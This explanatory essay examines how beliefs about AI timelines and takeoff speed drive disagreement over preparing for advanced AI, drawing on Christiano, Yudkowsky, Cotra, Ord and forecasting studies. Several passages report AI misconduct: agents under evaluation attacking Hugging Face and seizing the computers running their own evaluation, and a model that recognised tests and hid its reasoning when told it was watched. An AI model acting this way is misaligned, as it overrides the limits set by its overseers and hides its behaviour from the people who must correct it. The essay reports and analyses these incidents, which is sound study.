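# How expectations about the pace of AI progress shape disagreement over preparing for advanced AI

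## What people mean by the pace of AI progress

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how urgently to prepare for it, often while agreeing about what existing systems can do. For example, two officials in the same ministry might both accept that today's models write working software and pass professional exams, and both might have seen them fail at tasks a trainee could finish. One official wants emergency plans and tighter security at AI companies within the year, because she expects systems within a few years that are more capable than the people who built them. The other expects better versions of the tools he already has, so he would wait until particular harms appear and regulate those.

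Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that specialists with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, also often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Language models drafted most of this study for RAND, an American research organisation, and its human authors checked it, so it is more useful as a summary of positions than as evidence for any of them. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people use "fast" to mean different things.

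### Three speeds

A person who says that AI is moving fast may be talking about the timeline, which is how long it will take until a stated level of AI exists. The estimate depends heavily on the level chosen. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though many readers would take those for nearly the same event.

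Takeoff speed can mean how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or how quickly it goes from human-level ability to transforming the world. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed", the rate at which AI itself improves around and past human level, from "impact takeoff speed", the rate at which its effect on the world grows.

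The impact of a technology depends on its diffusion, meaning its spread into products, workplaces and institutions, which can lag far behind its invention. Suppose a laboratory finishes a system in 2030 that reads scans, drafts contracts and keeps accounts as well as good professionals do. Regulators spend years deciding who is liable when it misreads a scan, hospitals have to rebuild their record-keeping around it, and anything that needs a robot or a new factory changes more slowly than software. In 2045 the employment figures still look ordinary. Sarma and colleagues use the same two dates to argue that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, their term for roughly this level of AI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They also warn that very capable systems might speed up their own adoption, in which case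 the delays of earlier technologies would be a poor guide.

AI could also improve very quickly inside a few companies while having little effect on the wider economy. Some people find that prospect especially worrying, because outsiders would have little to observe until a company decided to release something. Another possibility is that advanced AI arrives early and then improves slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for this path and suggests that it is what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, means by slow takeoff. It argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some of the time before takeoff to have more during it. It also argues that slow takeoff is more likely if advanced AI comes soon. A common reason for thinking so is that an early arrival leaves developers less spare computing power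 to add all at once. That reason seems weak to me, since companies can still buy far more computing power over the next few years, and an early system might therefore have plenty of room for a sudden scale-up.

### Discontinuity, acceleration and steady growth

AI progress can vary in shape as well as speed. Suppose someone scores the best AI system once a year. Scores of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 show fast but steady growth, because the score doubles every year. Acceleration is a lasting increase in the growth rate without a sudden jump in level, as in 1, 2, 4, 12, 36, 108, where the score doubles at first and triples from the fourth year on. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. In the series 1, 2, 4, 64, 128, 256, the score reaches 64 in the fourth year, three years earlier than on the old trend, and then goes back to doubling every year.

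These definitions are harder to apply partway through such a series. A reading of 12 when the trend implied 8 could be the start of an acceleration or a small one-off jump, and people can tell which only after seeing the following years' readings.

In this debate, "gradual" progress usually means progress without a jump, which can still be fast. For example, a score that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years without ever departing from its trend.

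### The debate from 1965 to 2018

The argument for a very fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) considered a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wanted such a machine built soon, and his article opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. But the argument doesn't establish how long each generation of machines would need to design its successor, which might be an afternoon or ten years.

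In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts how long the transition to advanced AI would take. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes their positions. Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries and no single moment counts as the start. Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Hanson also thought that the first advanced AIs would be software copies of human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, which counts against that forecast, but a gradual transition does not depend on it.

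In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of "takeoff" as the time between human-level AI and superintelligent AI. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The start of this interval is imprecise because AI can be far better than people at one task and worse at another. The end is imprecise because Bostrom's "superintelligence" includes minds that greatly outdo any individual and, in a stronger version, minds that outdo all of humanity combined.

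Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to define slow takeoff by economic growth instead. Takeoff is slow by his test if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a single year. World output now grows roughly 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years, while a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano's "slow" therefore means growth at more than six times the present rate, and a transition that takes a few years would be slow by his test but moderate in Bostrom's terms.

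He expected it because a somewhat worse version of any machine is easier to build than the machine itself and so will probably come first, and a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world considerably. He thought the history of technology strongly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched economic history for exceptions using Christiano's four-to-one ratio. He looked for periods in which output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The three centuries after 1300 come close, because output doubled during that time but had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years. Kokotajlo did not count this as a true exception because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and because some of the growth after 1300 was recovery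 from a decline between 1100 and 1300.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a numerical example of a takeoff that passes the test for being slow. Human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year, from about 1 to 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output, the sum of the two, therefore goes from 101 to 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The last step is the first one-year doubling. Output almost exactly doubles over the four years before it, and a little human growth would complete that doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff. The yearly growth rates are 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 per cent, so a finance minister who notices something odd at the end of the 7 per cent year has two years left before the year in which the economy doubles.

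### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated Christiano's essay in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky rejects the view that annual growth will climb through 30 per cent on its way to thousands of per cent. He expects world output to grow at about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He argues that output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, and that it would take something like an AI that builds its own nanotechnology to move it off that trend permanently.

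Most of Yudkowsky's reply disputes one step in Christiano's reasoning, from "a slightly worse AI will come first" to "the slightly worse AI will have nearly as much impact". He accepts that there will be precursors, just as there was a nuclear pile that almost sustained a chain reaction an hour before the first one did. But he asks where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates the point with an imagined AI that has something like an IQ, which triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the year it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Progress is steady throughout on the right measure, which nobody is tracking.

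He also gives reasons why middling AI might barely show up in economic statistics. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road until after superintelligence arrives. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes up most of the time. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to avoid doing anything suspicious until it could hide everything.

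Christiano and Yudkowsky spend much of the exchange on chimpanzees. A modest amount of evolution separates human brains from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build spacecraft, which looks like a discontinuity. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so easy improvements in those abilities lay unused. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argues, and will pick up such improvements as they go. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change in design can open up many fields at once. The Astral Codex Ten essay agrees with Christiano at least that the analogy should not be given much weight. That seems right, but it only removes an argument for a jump. Whether AI research will find a small design change that opens up many fields remains an open question.

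Yudkowsky and Christiano reach a similar standoff over self-improvement. Yudkowsky asks why the economy's usual growth rates should hold once minds a million times faster than ours are doing the research. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. This is a good reply to someone who predicts a discontinuity, but a weaker one to someone who predicts great speed, because the mediocre stage could be short.

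Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views are closer than the labels suggest, since Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Economic growth data can't settle their disagreement early enough to be useful, because years of ordinary growth are compatible with both views, and Yudkowsky expects growth to stay ordinary until the end.

### Two positions from April 2025, and a third

Two publications from April 2025 have become the usual reference points. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which the AI of 2025 improves rapidly until AI automates AI research. Each generation of systems then helps produce the next one sooner.

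*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as another general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects take decades to spread through an economy. Sarma and colleagues classify it as more sceptical about the speed of economic change than about what AI will be able to do.

*AI 2027* is mostly about the timeline and takeoff, while *AI as Normal Technology* is mostly about diffusion, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Sarma and colleagues allow that *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, because reaching AGI soon does not imply a jump afterwards.

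People who hold a third position expect lasting bottlenecks to limit how fast AI improves, however much AI contributes to research. On this view, a decade or more might separate systems that can fully automate research and development from superintelligent ones. New algorithms may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, or progress may wait on hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI cannot easily speed up. This position differs from Christiano's gradualism because he expects a dramatic speed-up, though without a jump. It also differs from the argument about diffusion because the obstacles slow the building of better AI as well as its use. Critics say that people who hold this view underestimate both how much AI could speed up research and how well capable systems could get around obstacles.

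### What counts as preparation

Preparation means measures that people take before advanced AI arrives. It includes research on making AI systems safe, security against model theft, and monitoring of what new systems can do. It also includes laws, institutions with the staff and powers to act on the monitoring results, and plans for workers and public finances in case the economy changes quickly. A retraining scheme, for example, counts as preparation only if a government drafts and funds it before mass layoffs happen.

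Some authors think preparing for advanced AI involves much more than keeping it under control. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also includes norms, laws and institutions for the rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space, and ways of using AI to help a society reason together better. Forethought argues for doing this work early because, in an intelligence explosion, these questions would arrive much faster than human institutions can handle, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Someone who expects society to have decades to adjust can agree that all of this work matters and still postpone most of it.

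## How a belief about pace changes the case for preparing now

A government that starts preparing for advanced AI this year may spend money on a danger that is decades away, but if it waits, it may run out of time. Expectations about pace affect this choice in several ways, which are easier to distinguish using a small example with made-up numbers.

### When an early start is worth its cost

Suppose preparing early costs 1 unit more than waiting for clear signs before preparing. If advanced AI arrives while the country is unprepared, the harm is H units. Let p be the chance that AI arrives before late preparation could finish, and e the share of the harm that early preparation prevents. Preparing early then prevents p × e × H units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if p × e × H exceeds 1.

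If H = 20 and preparation works perfectly (e = 1), the threshold is p = 5%. Someone who puts p at 3% expects an early start to save 0.6 and waits, while someone who puts it at 10% expects to save 2 and starts. They can agree about everything except pace and still want opposite policies. If H = 200, the threshold falls to 0.5%, so both start and their disagreement about pace no longer affects this decision.

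A higher p does not always justify starting early. With p = 40% and H = 20, a measure that prevents only a tenth of the harm (e = 0.1) saves 0.8, which is less than it costs. Someone who expects very fast change may therefore see no point in preparing, and may favour the same policy as someone who expects nothing to happen for decades. To change their minds, the second person would need a reason to think that AI is coming sooner, and the first would need a measure that works. At the same p and H, any measure that prevents more than an eighth of the harm is worth its cost.

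### Time, warning and smaller failures

The simplest link between pace and urgency is the time left to prepare. Suppose a country needs six years to pass a law, set up a regulator and hire people who understand the technology. An official who expects advanced AI in four years thinks the country is already late. One who expects it in forty years, and thinks there is almost no chance of it arriving much sooner, sees no need to begin before the 2050s.

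Late preparation begins when some warning sign appears, so p also depends on how long the warning lasts. For example, two people may both expect advanced AI in 2040 and agree that preparing will take a six-year programme. The one who expects ten years of obvious economic upheaval first can wait for it to start and still finish in time, while the one who expects only a year of upheaval has to start preparing before it begins.

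Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a long warning, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. They write that a company could multiply its workforce 100,000 times over once it trains AI that can fully replace its employees. If those AIs did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

A warning helps only if people act on it. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky doubts that they would. He argues that a large disaster need not follow a smaller one of the same kind, and gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Even Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves, did not produce the response he thinks it called for. Regulators kept to their leisurely pace, and rich countries that had most of their own vaccines did not rush to build more factories.

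In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *ModelTalk*, a September podcast episode with Lambert and Schneider, Sun recalls that the attack had attracted some notice by mid-August but was not yet a big story. It became one after later reports showed that it was much worse than people had thought, and after worry about AI safety merged with existing public anger about data centres. The warning did move opinion, which counts against Yudkowsky's pessimism. But an unrelated grievance helped, and the change took weeks, which would be a large part of the time available in a takeoff that lasts a few months.

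Slow progress also gives people more chances to learn from survivable failures. They can study an accident, fix its cause, and be better prepared for the next generation of systems, which raises e. According to the host's introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a lecture series from November 2026, Christiano (2026) thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. The main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles.

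In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger thezvi (2026) discusses the worry that a similar incident with a far more capable model could be hard to recover from. He thinks many people would reject this claim, and that much of their disagreement with Christiano rests on it. He also lists ways such an incident might end well. For instance, the AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible.

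Developers also have to see failures to learn from them. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, its developers may have no small failures to learn from, however slowly AI improves.

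### What a short lead is worth

A company with the best model has less reason to fear its rivals if they need years to catch up than if its head start is worth little. How much there is to gain also affects how willing anyone is to slow down. Rodriguez notes that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and take its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. So each company may keep going even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

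In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra offers a way to measure what a lead is worth. She starts with the average rate at which human scientists and engineers have improved physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics over the last 20 years or so. Then she supposes AI automates all of the scientists' and engineers' intellectual work in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human rate, these fields will make in each calendar year.

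The value of a six-month lead depends on how many years' worth of technological progress happen in a calendar year. If the rate is 1, the lead amounts to half a year of technology, which a rival can tolerate. If the rate is 10, it amounts to five years, roughly the difference between an army's new equipment and the generation before it. If the rate is 400, it amounts to two centuries. Cotra thinks a six-month lead in AI that becomes a centuries-long lead in weapons would probably let one country impose its will on all the others, but that conclusion requires a rate in the hundreds.

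On the fast view she describes, AI research feeds on itself for months until AI is unfathomably superhuman. Physical technology improves little during that time, then makes centuries' worth of progress within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical side of its own production, including chips and factories, so people would see changes in the physical world before science is fully automated. The world would still become unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They may think AI will make research modestly faster, or that it will only prevent a slowdown that would otherwise happen.

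Even a tenfold speedup would put great pressure on institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for Forethought, argues that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It imagines the last century happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours and President Kennedy having 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if the real decision had been made within 24 hours, it would have been quite different and much riskier. Because people would not think any faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

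### Cotra's explanation of the disagreement

Cotra uses the yardstick to explain why people who all expect AGI within ten years still disagree about the danger. She thinks their disagreement is "secretly still mostly about timelines". Those who are less worried expect AGI soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world, so they expect a very slow takeoff. This difference would also explain why the two groups disagree about whether misaligned AI could drive humanity to extinction and whether anyone should slow AI down.

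People define AGI differently, which hides part of this disagreement. She says people who expect AGI in a year or two are more likely to mean a milder version of it, which makes the period from AGI to radical superintelligence look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

Cotra presents this as a suspicion and cites no survey. In *The Three AI Pills*, thezvi similarly claims that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about its future capabilities, but this includes how capable AI will become as well as how fast. People who agree about pace can still disagree about preparing. In the worked example, two people might both expect a rate of 10 and put p at 40%, while one of them trusts AI companies to keep their systems under control and therefore thinks H is small. Or they might agree about H and disagree about whether any measure would help. Takeoff speed could still be the largest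 source of disagreement, but Cotra's argument alone can't establish that.

### Smith's argument that slowing down buys little

In November 2026 the economics blogger Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion that people were having the wrong debate, because slowing AI progress would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. If there is some level of ability at which AI can start an intelligence explosion, he wrote, AI will reach it. Halving the rate of progress would move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037.

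Smith thinks only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could achieve such a halt. He quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that a law against such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first. Smith is a little more optimistic than Vinge and thinks frightened governments could manage a slowdown. But he expects an explosion to outpace AI safety research immediately, so he doesn't think extra years of that research would make the explosion safe.

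In the worked example, this amounts to saying that e is close to zero for a slowdown. Smith adds that a few years seem especially trivial to anyone who expects a catastrophe. The arithmetic suggests otherwise, because the larger the harm, the smaller the share of it a measure has to prevent to be worthwhile. With p = 40% and H = 200, a slowdown that costs 1 breaks even if it prevents 1.25% of the harm. Slowing AI could cost much more, since it may delay new medicines and other benefits, but at a cost of 5 it still needs to prevent only 6.25%.

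The extra years could also give some useful measure time to finish. For example, a three-year programme starting in late 2026 would finish in late 2029, too late for an explosion in 2028 but in time for one in 2030. Smith had made a similar point himself in August 2026, when he introduced Fist and Khan's guest essay, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. He wrote that slowing down could conceivably allow time for precautions such as better security around biology laboratories and better alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Laboratory security doesn't depend on safety researchers keeping up with a superintelligence.

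Christiano's lectures suggest another answer, though he was not replying to Smith. The host introduces him as thinking that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Christiano explains why slowing down later would otherwise be hard. If a company built very powerful AI and then delayed its release for safety reasons, somebody might well steal the system, or the techniques for building it might leak. Someone else would then go ahead while the company waited.

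A delay before an explosion could thus make possible a delay during it, which Cotra thinks would be valuable. She would gladly take a year or two to absorb technology from 2100 before dealing with technology from 2200. This fits the argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.

Smith's argument is strong against a slowdown that people treat as an end in itself, but much weaker if they use the time to build something that works at the threshold. The main question is whether they can, which depends partly on whether governments could hold several companies back for months when each has a strong reason to continue. That is a smaller task than the permanent halt Smith thinks impossible, but no one has shown that it is feasible.

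Some forecasters have also become more eager to slow AI as their timelines have shortened. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The post calls a pause or substantial slowdown "incredibly urgent" if that date is right. People who draw this conclusion must either expect a slowdown to prevent more of the harm than Smith expects, or think the harm is so large that preventing a small share of it justifies slowing down.

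### Christiano's argument that a slow takeoff means large effects sooner

Christiano argued in 2018 that people who expect a slow takeoff have reason to prepare now rather than wait. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. In a passage that appears in his exchange with Yudkowsky, he says the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence exists. If weaker systems already have enormous effects, a slow takeoff means that AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner".

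Suppose two people agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2040. The first expects a slow takeoff and might predict serious upheaval from 2034, while the second expects a fast one and might predict upheaval only in 2039. The first person has an earlier deadline for preparing unemployment insurance, election security and anything else the upheaval would strain, though both have the same deadline for controlling superintelligence.

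Yudkowsky replies that the date when superintelligence becomes reachable can't be fixed at 2040, because it depends on the same beliefs about how AI improves that divide the two camps. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the upheaval they predict may start in 2044 rather than 2034, even though it starts longer before superintelligence. Cotra agrees that slower takeoff probably goes with longer timelines, but adds that it leaves room for more acceleration before AI fully automates science.

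Yudkowsky is right that "sooner" needs a reference point. Christiano's argument still shows that a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee plenty of time to prepare, because the first large effects could come well before superintelligence. But it doesn't establish that people who expect a slow takeoff should hurry more than people who expect a fast one, unless both groups agree on when superintelligence will arrive.

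Christiano has become more alarmed. In the interview that thezvi quotes, he says AI has moved much faster than he anticipated, and he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps a third if developers do not slow down. Superintelligence that soon, followed by explosive growth, would probably fail his test for a slow takeoff, because world output is still growing at its usual rate.

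### Which problems can wait for better AI

Another argument for waiting is that later AI will do the preparing better than people can. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the view that only alignment matters now. On this view, a badly misaligned superintelligent AI would take over and make all other plans irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to solve the other problems.

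They accept part of this argument. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for drug candidates by hand today helps only until that AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that can shape people's preferences, because both will probably come late. In the worked example, powerful AI shortens the time that late preparation needs, which lowers p.

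But some problems come before the AI that could solve them. AI might distort public debate before it is good enough to help govern that debate. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and if that group also controlled a later superintelligence, the superintelligence could not restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to arise before the risk of AI taking over on its own, because seizing power is easier for AIs when they are helping people who already have power.

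Some opportunities to prepare also disappear. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones they build later. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, even with very capable advisers. Choosing who will be in charge takes time too, because political terms last for years and companies may need months or years to replace a chief executive.

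Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, so both could gain from promising to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to make that promise. The argument is weaker if one side is confident of winning, and the promise has to bind a winner that could ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that such a deal is possible in principle.

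Early work can also change when superintelligent help becomes available, what form it takes and who gets it. For instance, procurement rules might prevent a minister from using advanced AI during a crisis, and officials could revise those rules today. Because events would move so quickly, getting such help even a few months earlier could matter a great deal.

The case for deferral is most doubtful for alignment. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra, says every major AI company plans to use AI to work out how to make AI safe once it becomes really dangerous. That plan requires a period when AI is good enough to do the research but not yet good enough to cause a disaster. A fast takeoff shortens that period, so people who expect one have the most reason to worry about the plan.

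### Working on one speed while hoping for another

In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they think a slow takeoff, lasting years or decades, would probably go better than one lasting months or less. Researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also grow to match concern about climate change, which could lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Competitors would also have time to catch up, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord are unsure whether that would be good overall.

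One view is that people should push towards a slow takeoff where they can, but aim most safety research at a fast one. Few people would have worked on safety before a fast takeoff, so each additional researcher would make more difference. Suppose that each doubling of total research does the same amount of good, and that a slow takeoff is four times as likely but would attract 100 times as much research. One more researcher today would then do 25 times as much expected good by preparing for a fast takeoff as by preparing for a slow one.

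This reasoning applies to research meant to help if a fast takeoff happens, but not to decisions that affect which kind of takeoff happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate the difference with AI modelled on the brain. Such an AI would be hard to understand, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at improving itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely, so perhaps developers should prefer it.

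A commenter on the essay asked whether the answer depends on how likely people are to solve alignment in each case. In the worked example, if e is nearly zero in a fast takeoff, extra research there is wasted even though few others are doing it. The reply was that this justifies a modest adjustment, because nobody has robust arguments about how hard the problem is. Another commenter thought a fast takeoff too unlikely to focus on and suggested preparing for one lasting a few years. The essay's conclusion about research therefore depends on how likely each kind of takeoff is and how tractable alignment would be in it, and the essay estimates neither. Its point about influencing the speed of takeoff is stronger because it requires only the judgement that slow takeoffs go better.

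### Planning across many possible dates

The worked example assumes that each person knows p. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that nobody should be confident about when AI will transform the world. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to settle on a narrow range of years, and many of them are unsure themselves. At the time of Ord's essay, Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, thought 2028 was the single most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

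Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. For the decision to prepare now, the median matters less than the chance of an early arrival, and he gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years. If late preparation takes five years, then with e = 1 and H = 20 an early start saves an expected 4, four times what it costs.

He therefore recommends that governments hedge more against early arrival, giving it more weight than its probability alone would justify. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient credible date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

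Ord also warns people who already work on AI risk against planning only for advanced AI to arrive early. By 2035 the leading companies, the core technology and the government in Washington may all be different, so plans that depend on today's conditions may be useless. Some valuable projects, such as founding a research field or training students, take years to produce results. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a significant impact. If there is a one-in-five chance that advanced AI arrives before then, the book loses only a fifth of its expected value. He accepts, however, that direct work on safety may be worth more now, while few people are doing it.

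One objection to broad timelines is that new evidence can justify narrower ones. After METR's report, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all. But even thezvi, who takes that possibility very seriously, says that a good plan must work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and include a fallback if it doesn't. Some measures serve both cases well, but others involve a trade-off. For example, if a campaign stakes its credibility on 2027 and superintelligence doesn't arrive, few people may listen to it in 2029.

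### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. They can act early on weak evidence and risk adopting unnecessary or ineffective measures, or wait for strong evidence and risk acting too late. Faster progress makes the dilemma worse, because less time passes between the first strong evidence and the harm.

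Ord argues that waiting for certainty would fail because the uncertainty about dates will probably last until the events happen, and by then only the bluntest responses will be left. This is persuasive about the exact date, but some waiting can still be useful. For example, a government could learn within a year whether a particular safety test works, and it would be reasonable to wait for the result before requiring every company to use that test.

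Another response is to begin with measures that would cost little if the danger proved exaggerated. Fist and Khan recommend such "low-regret" actions so that the United States can slow the automation of AI research later if it has to. In the worked example, a measure that costs 0.1 instead of 1 lowers the threshold for p from 5% to 0.5% if it is equally effective. But low-cost measures are often less effective. If one costs a tenth as much and prevents a tenth as much harm, the threshold is still 5%. A government that wants to stop frontier development altogether can't do so at low cost, so it still has to decide how much evidence to wait for.

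## Studies of why people disagree about AI risk

Cotra suspects that people who disagree about the danger of AI mostly disagree about timelines. Researchers have looked for the sources of the disagreement by asking people on opposite sides what would change their minds and by analyzing public arguments.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 forecasters (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an unusually good record on short-run questions.

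Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median AI expert saw a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster put these at 2.13% and 0.38%. The study's organisers rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, but after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

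The groups often agreed about what AI would do in the near future. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both forecasts proved too late. The five-year gap between them seems too small to explain why the groups' estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold.

### Eight weeks of argument

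Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller project from April and May 2023 that partly tested this suspicion. A version of the report appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The organisers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They expected the other 11 participants, the "concerned" group, to put the risk above 10%. Most of the concerned group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved everyone in this group.

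The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where the two had to summarise each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the human population stayed below one million, or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

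The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Most of this small convergence came from the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could list most of the other's arguments at the end of the study, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagreed. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views leaves out that group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

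The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the difference. Many sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, so the organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the other group.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

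These answers are a fairly direct test of whether pace explains the disagreement. Suppose two people disagree about when AI will start building better AI, but both think this would be very dangerous. If they both assume it happens by 2030, they should give similar estimates of the risk.

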